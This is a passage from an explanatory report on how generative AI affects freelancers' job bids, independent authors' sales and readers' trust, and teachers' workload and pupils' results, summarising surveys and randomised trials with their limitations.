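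The extra time may have been worthwhile. When Cui and colleagues compared letters by the same person, each additional minute was associated with a rise of 0.09 percentage points in the chance of a job offer. That is large given that only 0.44% of bids written with the tool led to an offer. But people probably spend longer on jobs that suit them, which they would be more likely to get anyway. The measure also counts all the time between clicking the button and sending the bid, including any breaks.

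Spending more time on an AI draft doesn't seem to make it match the job description better. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that among letters written with the site's tool, those that bidders spent longer on were somewhat less tailored. If editing helps, it may be because the bidder adds something true about herself or removes phrases that sound like a chatbot.

### Who loses when letters stop being informative?

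Galdin and Silbert studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score letters from 0 to 18, mostly on whether the writer had read and understood the particular job. Before ChatGPT, a letter one standard deviation better helped a bidder as much as cutting her price by $25.67. From late March 2024 onwards, it helped only as much as a $14.85 cut.

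Employers had good reason to care about letters before ChatGPT. The average application took only about a minute and a half, but freelancers who spent longer on theirs were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers couldn't see how long an applicant had spent, but a tailored letter was a sign of that effort. In the later period, effort still predicted good ratings, but the quality of the letter no longer did.

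To estimate who loses from this, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT. They used the economist Michael Spence's 1973 idea that a signal is informative if able people can send it with less effort than others, because they will then send more of it. They then simulated what would happen if letters took no effort to write and employers could therefore learn nothing from them, with everything else unchanged.

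In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The results also depended on a freelancer's costs, roughly the lowest price she would accept for the job.

| Freelancers | Change in how often employers hired them |
|---|---|
| Most able fifth, lowest costs | −14.9% |
| Most able fifth, highest costs | −24.1% |
| Least able fifth, lowest costs | +13.8% |
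| Least able fifth, highest costs | +38.6% |

Able freelancers tended to have higher costs, so they did badly once employers had little besides price to judge them by. Reviews, location and the other details in a bid explained only about 3% of the differences in ability, so they were a poor substitute for letters. Average pay per job fell by 5%, from $108 to $103. Freelancers as a group were 4% worse off, even after counting the effort they saved on letters, while employers were very slightly better off.

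In the simulation, whether freelancers gain or lose depends on their ability. Everyone can produce a perfect letter without effort, so there are no non-users to penalise, and an able freelancer who loses work can't recover it by adopting AI.

These figures describe an extreme case, because real letters kept more than half of their value to employers. Galdin and Silbert also inferred ability rather than testing it. They used people's bids and the time they spent on their letters, assuming that able people find good letters easier to write, so a skilled programmer who hates writing letters would count as less able. Cui and colleagues didn't see pay fall in the first five months, but they studied a shorter period and different kinds of job.

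Bidding also became more crowded. The average coding job in Galdin and Silbert's data attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, and each application's chance of winning fell by more than half. AI makes it quicker to apply, which could explain part of the increase, but many newcomers also began bidding. The lower chance of winning affects bidders whether or not they use AI.

Newcomers may suffer most if employers rely more on past reviews, because they have none. An honest, careful letter used to be one of the few ways they could stand out. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests that employers could try someone out on the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. This would let newcomers prove themselves without relying on a letter, but it would take employers more time than reading a letter.

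## Independent authors: AI use, income and readers' reactions

Authors who sell directly to readers have no employer or client to please, but others in their field still pressure them over AI. In 2024 this caused a public row at NaNoWriMo (National Novel Writing Month), which challenged people to write a 50,000-word manuscript every November. The nonprofit behind it said it did not "explicitly support" or "explicitly condemn" any approach to writing, including AI, according to The Week's *A national writers nonprofit is the latest front in the war*. But 404 Media reports that the nonprofit also said condemning AI outright "has classist and ableist undertones", because writers differ in their abilities, education and command of the language they write in.

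Dataconomy (2024) reports that some disabled writers objected to the suggestion that they needed AI. Three members of NaNoWriMo's Writers Board resigned. File 770 (2024), a science-fiction news site, noted that NaNoWriMo had a new sponsor, ProWritingAid, which had added AI features to its software. Jane Friedman, who writes about the publishing business, thought the statement was far from neutral because most of it dealt with the objections to AI. NaNoWriMo quickly revised the statement.

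Other disabled writers find AI useful. In a survey by the newsletter platform Substack, several writers with dyslexia or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder said it helped them organise their thoughts, and a blind writer saw enormous potential for accessibility. AI can evidently remove a real obstacle for some disabled writers, but others manage without it and resent being used as an argument for it. The dispute was mainly about fairness, and the warning about money comes from other sources.

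### Four surveys of writers

Bernoff (2025) warns in *A.I. and the Writing Profession* that writers who don't use AI "are at risk of being left behind". He surveyed 291 fiction authors and 1,190 writing professionals such as marketers, journalists and ghostwriters. Gotham Ghostwriters, an agency that finds ghostwriters for clients, commissioned the survey. Writers' associations and newsletters shared it with their members and readers.

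Three other surveys cover people who mostly sell their writing to readers. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports on 258 published novelists, nine in ten of whom had traditional publishers. BRAID UK, a research programme backed by Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council, funded the survey, according to the Institute for the Future of Work's *AI, Copyright, and the Future of the Novel* (2026). BookBub, which promotes books to readers, surveyed 1,229 authors, most of them self-published. Substack surveyed about 2,000 of its own writers, artists and podcasters.

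| Survey | Share using AI | What it found about income |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, novelists | 33% | 39% said AI had already reduced their income |
| Bernoff, fiction authors | 42% | No comparison |
| BookBub, authors | 45% | No comparison |
| Substack, publishers of newsletters and podcasts | 45% | AI use was similar at all revenue levels |
| Bernoff, writing professionals | 61% | The heaviest users earned 64% more than non-users |

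None of these surveys compares the income of AI users with that of similar non-users. Bernoff's 64% comes closest to measuring a penalty for not using AI, with a median income of $120,100 for the heaviest users and $73,400 for non-users. But it combines all the writing professions, and some use AI far more than others. Among content marketing writers, 26% were heavy users and 27% were non-users, compared with 6% and 56% among journalists. As with Upwork's 34%, some or all of the gap may come from differences in pay between kinds of work.

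Lighter users' incomes also fit poorly with the idea that using more AI brings more money. People who used AI for three to five kinds of task a week had a median income of $100,000, while those who used it for one or two, or only occasionally, had a median of $101,200. The reported income gap is also no evidence about novelists, because Bernoff left fiction authors out of the comparison. AI CERTs' *Writers Using AI Earn 64% More, New Survey Finds* nevertheless uses the survey to promote courses, and warns that writers who resist AI face "pricing pressure and limited growth".

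Bernoff also asked 806 freelancers and people at small agencies how AI had changed their income. Among non-users, 44% said AI had reduced their income and 1% said it had increased it, compared with 31% and 25% of the heaviest users. Non-users reported worse effects, but someone who never uses AI has little reason to credit it with higher income. Even among the heaviest users, more reported a loss than a gain, which suggests that at least part of the loss affects users and non-users alike.

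Substack's result is more reassuring for people who decline AI, but it has similar weaknesses. Adoption was highest in technology, business and finance, and lowest in literature, music and art. If business newsletters earn more than literary ones, AI users should have earned more overall even if the tools didn't help them. They didn't earn more, so they may have earned less than non-users within some subjects. Substack also warns that its figures for people earning over $50,000 a year are less certain. The company offers AI tools itself, so it had no obvious reason to play down their benefits.

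Much of the income that novelists have lost may have come from work other than novels. Clementine Collett, who led the Cambridge study, says most authors also depend on work such as copywriting and translation, which is "rapidly drying up" because of AI. The median British author earned only £7,000 from writing in 2022. A novelist who refuses to use AI on her book can therefore still lose the work that supports her while she writes it, and using AI on the book wouldn't bring that work back.

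Most authors who decline AI say they do so on principle. In BookBub's survey, 84% of non-users considered it unethical, most often because AI companies had trained their models on copyrighted books without paying the authors. Over three quarters of non-users in Substack's survey also gave ethical reasons. Others enjoy doing the work themselves, or find that AI does it badly. The ethical objection doesn't depend on whether declining AI reduces an author's income, and some of these authors might well accept earning less.

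All four surveys are either at least a year old or undated. Gotham Ghostwriters has run a second survey, *AI and the Writing Profession Survey 2026* (2026), and plans to publish the results early next year. It could show whether writers who declined AI in 2025 have since earned less, but only if it follows the same people.

### Writing faster for the same readers

AI can speed up some kinds of writing. In a 2023 trial, the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang asked professionals to write short workplace texts, such as press releases. Those who had ChatGPT took about 40% less time, and graders rated their work about 18% higher. Today's models write much better, but writing a novel is very different from writing a press release.

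More recent experiments with creative work have had mixed results. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, studied professional illustrators rather than writers. AI helped them produce a decent picture sooner, but further effort improved it less, so a significant number saved time by settling for a worse final picture. Doshi and Hauser (2023), in *Generative artificial intelligence enhances creativity but reduces the diversity of novel content*, let some writers get ideas for short stories from AI. Their stories became more creative but also more alike. Using AI this way could help an individual author while making it harder for all authors to stand out.

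Working faster helps a novelist less than it helps someone with a queue of clients, because readers have limited time and money. Suppose the fans of a small genre buy 100,000 books a year from 100 authors, who each publish two books a year. Each book sells 500 copies, so each author sells 1,000. Half of the authors then start using AI and publish six books a year each. If readers like all the books equally, each book sells 250 copies, so each AI user sells 1,500 and each of the other authors sells 500. If readers are half as likely to buy an AI book, each AI user sells 1,200 copies and each of the others sells 800. If all 100 authors publish six books a year, each sells 1,000 copies again but has to produce three times as many books.

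This is the same adoption bind, except that authors are competing for readers' attention instead of clients' budgets. The bind would be weaker if the extra books attracted new readers or led existing ones to read more. Romance fans, for instance, may read several novels a week and welcome a favourite author's next one sooner.

Many authors who try AI don't publish faster afterwards. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the output of 824 authors before and after their first novel with a substantial amount of AI text. Only 311 published more books per month afterwards. Among those who released more AI books, about three quarters increased their output.

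### A flood of books on Amazon

The number of new e-books on Amazon rose from roughly 100,000 a month in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025, according to *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026). Reimers and Waldfogel ran over 50,000 of the books through an AI detector, which found almost no AI text in books published before 2023 but some in more than 60% of new titles by the end of 2025. Amazon said its own figures did not show a tripling but would not share them, FlowingData notes.

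Nonfiction grew fastest, and new travel titles rose about ninefold. A few people publish far faster than an ordinary writer could. Bill Johns has put 445 books written by ChatGPT on sale and aims to add ten a week, the most Amazon allows, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. Some of his books have never sold a copy.

Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of customer ratings to estimate how many people read a book. Books with AI text received about 61% fewer ratings than other books in the same category and month. Most of the difference reflected who used AI, because newcomers and authors whose earlier books had attracted few readers were the most likely to use it.

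The researchers also compared books by the same author, which comes closer to isolating AI's effect. In 2023, an author's books with AI text received about 35% fewer ratings than their other books. This gap later narrowed, apparently because the technology improved. Authors may save AI for books they care less about, so AI might not explain the whole gap.

Even if AI makes each book less popular, authors who decline it could earn less than those who use it to publish more. An author who publishes two books with AI in the time one would have taken, each with 35% fewer readers, ends up with 30% more readers in total, provided the two books don't compete with each other.

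Authors who had started publishing before ChatGPT published more books from 2024 onwards. A later version of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, reports that their output of books without AI text stayed stable. Those books also attracted about as many ratings as before. But authors can keep writing while earning less, and ratings don't record what readers paid.

Chakrabarty and colleagues used sales figures from one of the five biggest publishers. They sorted 14,419 novels released between January 2023 and March 2026, nearly all of them self-published, by how much of the text a detector flagged as AI-generated.

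| Novels | Share of titles | Share of revenue around launch |
|---|---|---|
| No AI text | 62.9% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% AI text | 17.1% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% AI text | 20.0% | 11.3% |

By these figures, a novel with no AI text earned on average about twice as much as one with a lot of it. Some AI books were very successful, though. The top one brought in $643,000 in its first year, before Amazon took its share. AI-heavy novels' share of sales also grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in spring 2026.

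Other authors earned less per book over the same period. Average revenue per book fell in seven of eight genres between novels launched in 2023 and those launched in 2025, even among books with no AI text. Revenue covers each book's pre-orders and first 90 days on sale, so newer books are not at a disadvantage.

That comparison is better than the paper's most dramatic one, which found that the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. The data include only books published since January 2023, so both figures started near zero. Books also tend to sell less as they age, so revenue per book would probably have fallen as the collection grew even if nobody had used AI.

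There is some evidence that AI caused at least part of the fall in earnings at launch. In fantasy and horror, where AI arrived latest and was least used, revenue per book without AI text rose by 35%. Books without AI text also had a smaller lead in genres with more titles on Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, which would make sense if people are more willing to try an unknown author when the book costs them nothing extra. But revenue in a single genre can rise for reasons unrelated to AI, and Chakrabarty and colleagues describe all these results as associations. The *Fortune* headline of Rogelberg (2026), *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, is less cautious and describes the flood as "coming at the expense of paychecks for human authors".

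The mix of authors publishing books without AI text also changed between 2023 and 2025, which could have shifted those books' average sales even if no author's sales had changed. Reimers and Waldfogel found that less successful authors were more likely to adopt AI, and their departure from this group should have raised its average. Self-published novelists have probably lost some income per book to the increase in new titles. This loss is mainly market-wide, because books by AI users face the same competition. Neither study shows whether a novelist who took up AI earned more that year than a similar one who declined.

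### What readers think of an AI label

Readers might protect authors who decline AI by refusing to buy from those who use it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes several experiments in which people tended to think less of a work when they believed AI made it. In 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, people who disclosed using AI lost others' trust, much as employees in the workplace experiments seemed lazier for using it. In another experiment, 565 people saw identical paintings and rated those labeled as AI-made less beautiful and less meaningful. People also preferred news articles they thought a person had written, even though readers who didn't know the source found computer-written ones more credible.

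The experiments record opinions, so they can't show how many sales an author would lose by being open about AI. Giving a book a low rating is free, but refusing to buy AI novels can mean paying several pounds more for another book. A reader who disapproves of them might still buy one for 99p if she likes the cover and the plot.

The Amazon figures record purchases, but almost none of the buyers knew whether a book contained AI text. Amazon requires authors to tell it about AI-generated text, though not about AI assistance, and it doesn't pass the information on to customers. None of the 14,419 novels came with a statement of whether it contained AI text. Their sales show that many readers will buy AI-written fiction when they aren't told about it. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the lack of disclosure may help AI books compete, but they have no data to test this.

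In BookBub's survey, 74% of authors who used AI did not tell their readers. Some saw no need because they used it only for research or advertising, and one compared this silence to not disclosing a ghostwriter. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) presented 727 people with imagined cases and found that readers were more likely than writers to think disclosure necessary. Bernoff found that 91% of writing professionals who didn't use AI thought writing produced with its help should always carry a label, compared with 25% of the heaviest users.

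Publishers can also punish AI use. In 2026 Hachette cancelled a horror novel, *Shy Girl*, after an independent analysis found that AI had written most of it. Self-published authors who hope for a contract with a large publisher therefore take a risk by using AI to write their books, even if those books sell well.

Readers' distrust can also hurt authors who decline AI. Readers who know that some books are AI-written but can't tell which may suspect any book. Some novelists told the Cambridge researchers that they feared such suspicions would damage their reputation. Others had found books on Amazon under their names that they hadn't written.

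Substack has introduced an AI detector, and it encourages writers to add a statement called "How I make this". The company told 404 Media that these tools don't affect how readers discover newsletters. One critic in the same article worried that detectors wrongly flag neurodivergent writers and people writing in a second language. If so, some writers who have never used AI would have to defend themselves against false accusations.

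A label for human writing would let these authors tell readers up front that they didn't use AI. Kevin Duffy, who founded the small British publisher Bluemoose Books, plans to put an "AI free" stamp on his covers and let the public decide whether to buy. He has given no sales figures, so the stamp is not yet evidence of demand. Readers would also have to trust the label, since an author who secretly used AI could make the same promise.

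The novelist Tracy Chevalier fears that readers will buy AI novels because they are cheaper, "the way we buy machine-made jumpers" instead of hand-knitted ones. Some participants in the Cambridge study likewise imagined human-written novels becoming a luxury, which might suit a few famous authors but leave the rest with fewer readers.

An online bookshop could find out fairly easily by showing the stamp to a randomly chosen half of its customers, keeping the price the same, and counting how many in each half bought the book. Repeating the test with a cheaper AI novel alongside would show how much extra readers will pay for a human author.

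## Teachers: time saved, pupils' results and pressure to adopt

Most teachers can't lose customers to a faster colleague. Their pay usually follows a scale, and parents rarely choose a school because its worksheets are ready sooner. The Danish pay records showed no significant effect of chatbot use on teachers' earnings. A teacher who declines AI could still be worse off if she works longer hours than her colleagues, if her pupils learn less than theirs, or if her school counts AI use in appraisals or hiring. (Teachers who sell private lessons or worksheets are in much the same position as freelancers.)

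### Twenty-five minutes or six hours a week

The best evidence on workload comes from a trial in England, reported in *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024). In the summer term of 2024, the trial randomly assigned 68 schools, with 259 science teachers, to two groups. Teachers in one group were to use ChatGPT to prepare lessons for pupils aged 11 to 13, while those in the other agreed to prepare theirs without any generative AI. Many trials let the comparison group use any AI, so this one comes unusually close to comparing users with non-users.

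In the second half of the ten-week trial, teachers in the ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing these lessons, compared with 81.5 for the other group, a saving of 25.3 minutes, or 31%. Experts who didn't know which teachers had used ChatGPT compared samples of the two groups' materials and found no sign that the quality differed. They didn't assess the lessons themselves or what pupils learned. The Education Endowment Foundation, the charity that commissioned the trial, gives the evidence for the time saving a high security rating in *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*.

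The trial used a chatbot from 2024 that is now outdated, and today's tools could well save more time. The teachers also had an online guide by the consultancy Bain & Company. They typically used ChatGPT for only one or two activities, such as writing quiz questions, and they used it less as the weeks went by.

Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), a survey of 2,232 American public school teachers for the Walton Family Foundation, gives a much larger figure. About a third used AI at least weekly, and they estimated that it saved them an average of 5.9 hours a week. Gallup calculated that this adds up to about six weeks a year, based on a teacher's contract of 37.4 weeks at 37.5 hours a week. It calls this saving an "AI dividend", available "only for those who invest". American teachers say they work about 50 hours a week, and at that rate the saving is closer to four and a half weeks.

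The two figures cover different amounts of work. The English trial measured only the time spent preparing science lessons for one or two year groups, which were usually part of a teacher's timetable. Gallup added up savings on six tasks across the whole job, including marking and paperwork. If a science teacher in England spent five hours a week preparing all her lessons, a 31% saving would give her back about an hour and a half. She would have to spend 19 hours a week on preparation to save 5.9 hours at that rate.

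The two estimates also cover different teachers. The English average includes all teachers in the schools assigned to ChatGPT by lottery, whether or not they wanted to use it. Gallup's includes only teachers who had chosen to use AI every week, presumably because they found it useful. Gallup's monthly users estimated that they saved 2.9 hours. Averaged over all teachers, counting non-users as saving nothing, the figure was 1.7 hours in schools without an AI policy and 2.3 hours in schools with one.

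Gallup's method may inflate the total as well. Teachers estimated their savings on each task to the nearest half hour. Someone who saved 20 minutes on each of the six tasks would save two hours, but rounding would turn that into three. Rounding could also reduce a ten-minute saving to zero, so the error can go either way. A bigger worry is that people misjudge how much time AI saves them, as METR's programmers did.

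A teacher who declines AI probably gives up more than 25 minutes a week, since she has other classes and plenty of paperwork. Nearly six hours looks like an enthusiast's estimate, but even one or two would matter to someone working 50 hours a week. A teacher on a fixed salary can also keep the benefit, which a freelancer often can't. Her school might give her more to do, but the teachers in England typically used the time for other planning or teaching tasks, or to reduce their overall workload.

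Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* reports that by autumn 2025, most teachers polled by the British service Teacher Tapp used AI for school work every week, and only 12% had never used it. Many used it to plan lessons (54%) or write to parents (41%), but few used it while teaching (11%).

Surveys can count educators as AI users even if they have barely tried it. THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026) describes a survey of 11,500 teachers, administrators and support staff by TPT, an online marketplace for educators. The 80% includes the 22% of respondents who had tried AI once or twice. Another fifth had never used it, so about two in five of the educators surveyed do nearly all their work without AI.

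### Extra work for teachers who never use it

AI also creates work for teachers who don't use it. Humlum and Vestergaard found that 10% of Danish teachers who had never used a chatbot had new work because of AI, mostly from dealing with pupils' use of it. A teacher might have to work out whether a pupil wrote an essay without AI, or replace homework that a chatbot can do.

Pupils' habits suggest that teachers elsewhere also often have to check essays for AI use. Gallup cites a separate survey in which 53% of American high school students used AI weekly, and 35% said that most or all of their classmates used it when they weren't supposed to. Like a market-wide loss, this burden falls on teachers whether or not they use AI themselves, but they lose time rather than money. A teacher who uses AI might recognise a chatbot's style sooner, but she still has to read the suspicious essays.

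### Lessons prepared with AI

Saving time on preparation could harm pupils if the lessons get worse. Sungu, Lira and Duckworth tested this in *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* by randomly giving some teachers at a chain of Turkish private schools an AI assistant. The trial followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils for ten weeks in spring 2025 (Barshay, 2026, *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*). The assistant ran on ChatGPT and followed the Turkish curriculum. Teachers mainly used it to write lecture notes, assignments and exams.

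Their pupils found the courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Motivation fell modestly, by 0.11 standard deviations, and average achievement did not change. But pupils of weaker teachers (those whose classes already had lower marks) became less confident and did worse in standardised exams. Outside examiners ran the exams, so changes in how teachers marked their own pupils can't explain the lower scores.

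Weaker business owners in the Kenyan trial also did worse with AI, whereas weaker customer service agents gained the most from it. Sungu suspects that good teachers treat the assistant's output as a first draft and weaker ones use it unchanged. This is a guess, because the researchers did not watch any lessons or analyse the materials.

The Turkish result doesn't necessarily contradict the English panel's finding that the materials were just as good. Sungu told Barshay that AI-made material might be "technically good enough" but lack the teacher's own style. Pupils can also find a sound worksheet boring if they have already seen many like it.

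Teachers in the Turkish comparison group could use other AI tools. The trial therefore measures the effect of supplying a particular assistant, and it might have found a larger difference if the comparison group had used no AI. It provides no evidence that a teacher who writes her own lessons holds her pupils back. Declining the assistant may even have been the better choice for a teacher who was already struggling.

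The teachers disagreed on whether AI helped pupils learn. On average their views did not change, but those who had used AI a lot before the trial became more pessimistic and those who had used it less became more optimistic. The researchers suggest that teachers' initial awe of AI wears off.

### AI tutors

A teacher can also decline to let pupils use AI. Four randomised trials reported in 2026 measured how giving classes an AI tutor or something similar affected pupils' results.

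| Where | Students | Effect on results, in standard deviations | New rank of a student who started 50th from the bottom out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, maths | 1,763 pupils | +0.26 | 60th |
| Tennessee, remedial maths | Pupils in 18 middle schools | +0.06 to +0.08 per year | 52nd or 53rd |
| One US university, many subjects | 2,379 undergraduates | −0.37 | 36th |
| 19 universities, mostly applied science and maths | About 7,200 students | +0.32 | 63rd |

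The ranks are calculated on the assumption that marks follow a bell curve and the other students' results stay the same. For comparison, an earlier review of randomised trials in schools found a median improvement of 0.10.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone in late 2025. For eight weeks, half the classes used Gemini in two of their four weekly maths lessons, with pairs of pupils sharing a device. Google estimates that the gain equals at least a year of typical progress in poorer countries. The gain looks this large partly because pupils there usually progress slowly. The margin of error is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49.

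Google has an interest in the result, but it registered its plans in advance and hired an outside organisation to write and run the tests. If a mathematics teacher in one of these schools had declined to use Gemini, their class might well have learned less that term.

In the chatbot lessons, the teacher also introduced the goals, pupils worked in pairs, and the class then discussed what it had learned. Teachers in the comparison group had the same day of training but kept teaching standard lessons. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the pair work and discussion, which a teacher could introduce without AI. Google itself says the teachers' role was as essential as Gemini's.

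Stronger pupils gained most. Google estimated a benefit of about 0.45 standard deviations for a pupil who started one standard deviation above the average, and only 0.06 for one who started equally far below it. A teacher whose pupils are mostly behind may therefore give up very little by declining.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed remedial maths classes in Tennessee over two school years. A lottery chose which year groups in each school would practise on the website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints and asks questions instead of giving answers. The other year groups had their usual remedial lessons, often with practice software that had no AI tutor.

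The gains resembled those that earlier research found for Khan Academy without AI. Nearly all pupils tried the tutor, but the typical pupil messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, and most of the rest were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Khan Academy's leaders have called the tutor "a non-event" for most students.

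A teacher who wants her pupils to practise more could therefore probably use Khan Academy with its tutor, Khanmigo, switched off and lose little. The trial can't prove this, because no group used the website without the tutor. The tutor also began opening by default in January 2026, towards the end of the trial, and a later redesign brings it into practice sessions automatically. If pupils now talk to it more, its effect could be larger.

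Khan Academy's founder reads the trial more favourably. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan stresses an estimated gain of 0.14 standard deviations for pupils who took part actively for a full year. But that is the effect of the whole programme, including the extra practice, so it doesn't show what the AI added.

Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly gave some of 30 instructors at one US university an AI tutor for their courses in autumn 2025 (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). The tutor ran on GPT-4o, an old model by then, and drew on course materials the instructors chose. Students in courses with the tutor participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. Almost three quarters of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions. Only 11.3% were for practice or test preparation,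 and 0.7% were for feedback on their own work.

The fall of 0.37 comes from comparing sections of the same course. Across all courses the estimated fall was 0.29, which chance could more plausibly explain. With only 30 instructors, a few strict or lenient markers could also shift the average grade noticeably. Even so, the trial gives instructors no reason to fear that refusing such a tutor will harm their students. First-generation students, whose parents did not go to university, seem to have lost more than twice as much as the others, though one might have expected the tutor to help them most.

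Younger pupils may respond differently. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) compares the university trial with another study by the same researcher, which found tentative evidence that a little maths practice with AI might help struggling middle schoolers.

The strongest evidence that declining AI could hold students back comes from *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked instructors to design AI tools for their own classes and gave them technical help. Some instructors built tutors that asked questions instead of giving answers, and others had students interview simulated managers or customers. A lottery decided which classes got their tools immediately and which waited a term. The researchers compared results, mainly from supervised paper exams, with those of earlier years.

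Students in classes with the new tools did better, although the true effect could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.59 standard deviations. In a survey, those who said the AI had improved the course outnumbered those who said it had made it worse by 16 to 1. But course evaluations, which also covered the classes still waiting for the tools, showed no detectable rise in satisfaction.

Li and colleagues may be right to credit the freedom they gave instructors, but instructors in the single-university trial could also choose the materials and decide whether the tutor taught directly or asked questions. The trials' results may differ because of what students did with the tools. Most instructors in the larger trial made students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before seeing an answer, but even that trial was too small to show which designs worked.

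The study also provides little evidence about reluctant teachers, because instructors in the waiting classes had agreed to use AI too and were presumably keen to start. A teacher who dislikes AI and builds a tutor because her dean insists might get a worse result, and she could spend the time improving her course in another way.

Across the five trials, including the Turkish one, whether a class had AI predicts very little about its results. A teacher may hold her pupils back somewhat by declining a well-designed tool, and possibly more by adopting a poor one.

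### Appraisals, hiring and free training

Where appraisals take account of test scores, these results could affect a teacher's career whether or not she uses AI. If her colleagues' pupils use a good AI tutor and hers don't, she might look like a weaker teacher even though her own teaching hasn't changed. If the tutor is like the one at the single university, her colleagues might look weaker instead.

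A rule requiring AI use would be a more direct threat, but such rules appear to be much less common in schools than in technology and consulting firms. In Gallup's 2025 survey, only 19% of American teachers said their school had an AI policy, and a policy can restrict AI as well as encourage it.

A year later, Gallup's *Unclear and Unrealistic Expectations Threaten Teacher Retention and Wellbeing* (2026) found that 69% of teachers still had no guidance on using AI for one-to-one teaching, 58% had none for marking and feedback, and 47% had none for creating class materials. A head teacher who has given no guidance on using AI for marking is unlikely to have made its use a condition of a good appraisal. Some schools may still do so, which these averages would not show.

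There is even less evidence about hiring. The experiment with invented CVs didn't include teaching jobs, and head teachers might have other priorities. If heads started to favour AI users, the oldest applicants would be at somewhat of a disadvantage. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 69% of teachers with up to five years' experience had used AI for work that school year, compared with 55% of those with more than 20 years' experience.

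For now, teachers are more likely to be invited to use AI than ordered to. Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* announced the Sierra Leone result alongside new initiatives to build teachers' AI skills. Gallup warns that schools without training or policies may widen the gap between teachers who have AI skills and those who don't. In its 2025 survey, 68% of teachers had taken no AI training from their school or district, which left room for others to provide it.

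The best-known attempt to fill this gap is the National Academy for AI Instruction, which the American Federation of Teachers, one of the two large US teachers' unions, announced in July 2025. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to provide $23 million, and the academy aims to train 400,000 teachers over five years. The union's president, Randi Weingarten, argued that teachers should be the ones to steer how AI is used in classrooms. That is a reasonable aim, given that so many get no guidance from their employers.

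Critics say the companies are funding the academy to turn teachers, and through them pupils, into long-term customers. Both sides may be right, since a course can help teachers and also win customers. How useful it is to teachers depends largely on whether it also covers when to leave AI out of a lesson. The Turkish trial suggests that some teachers would benefit from that advice, but the academy's funders have little to gain from offering it.
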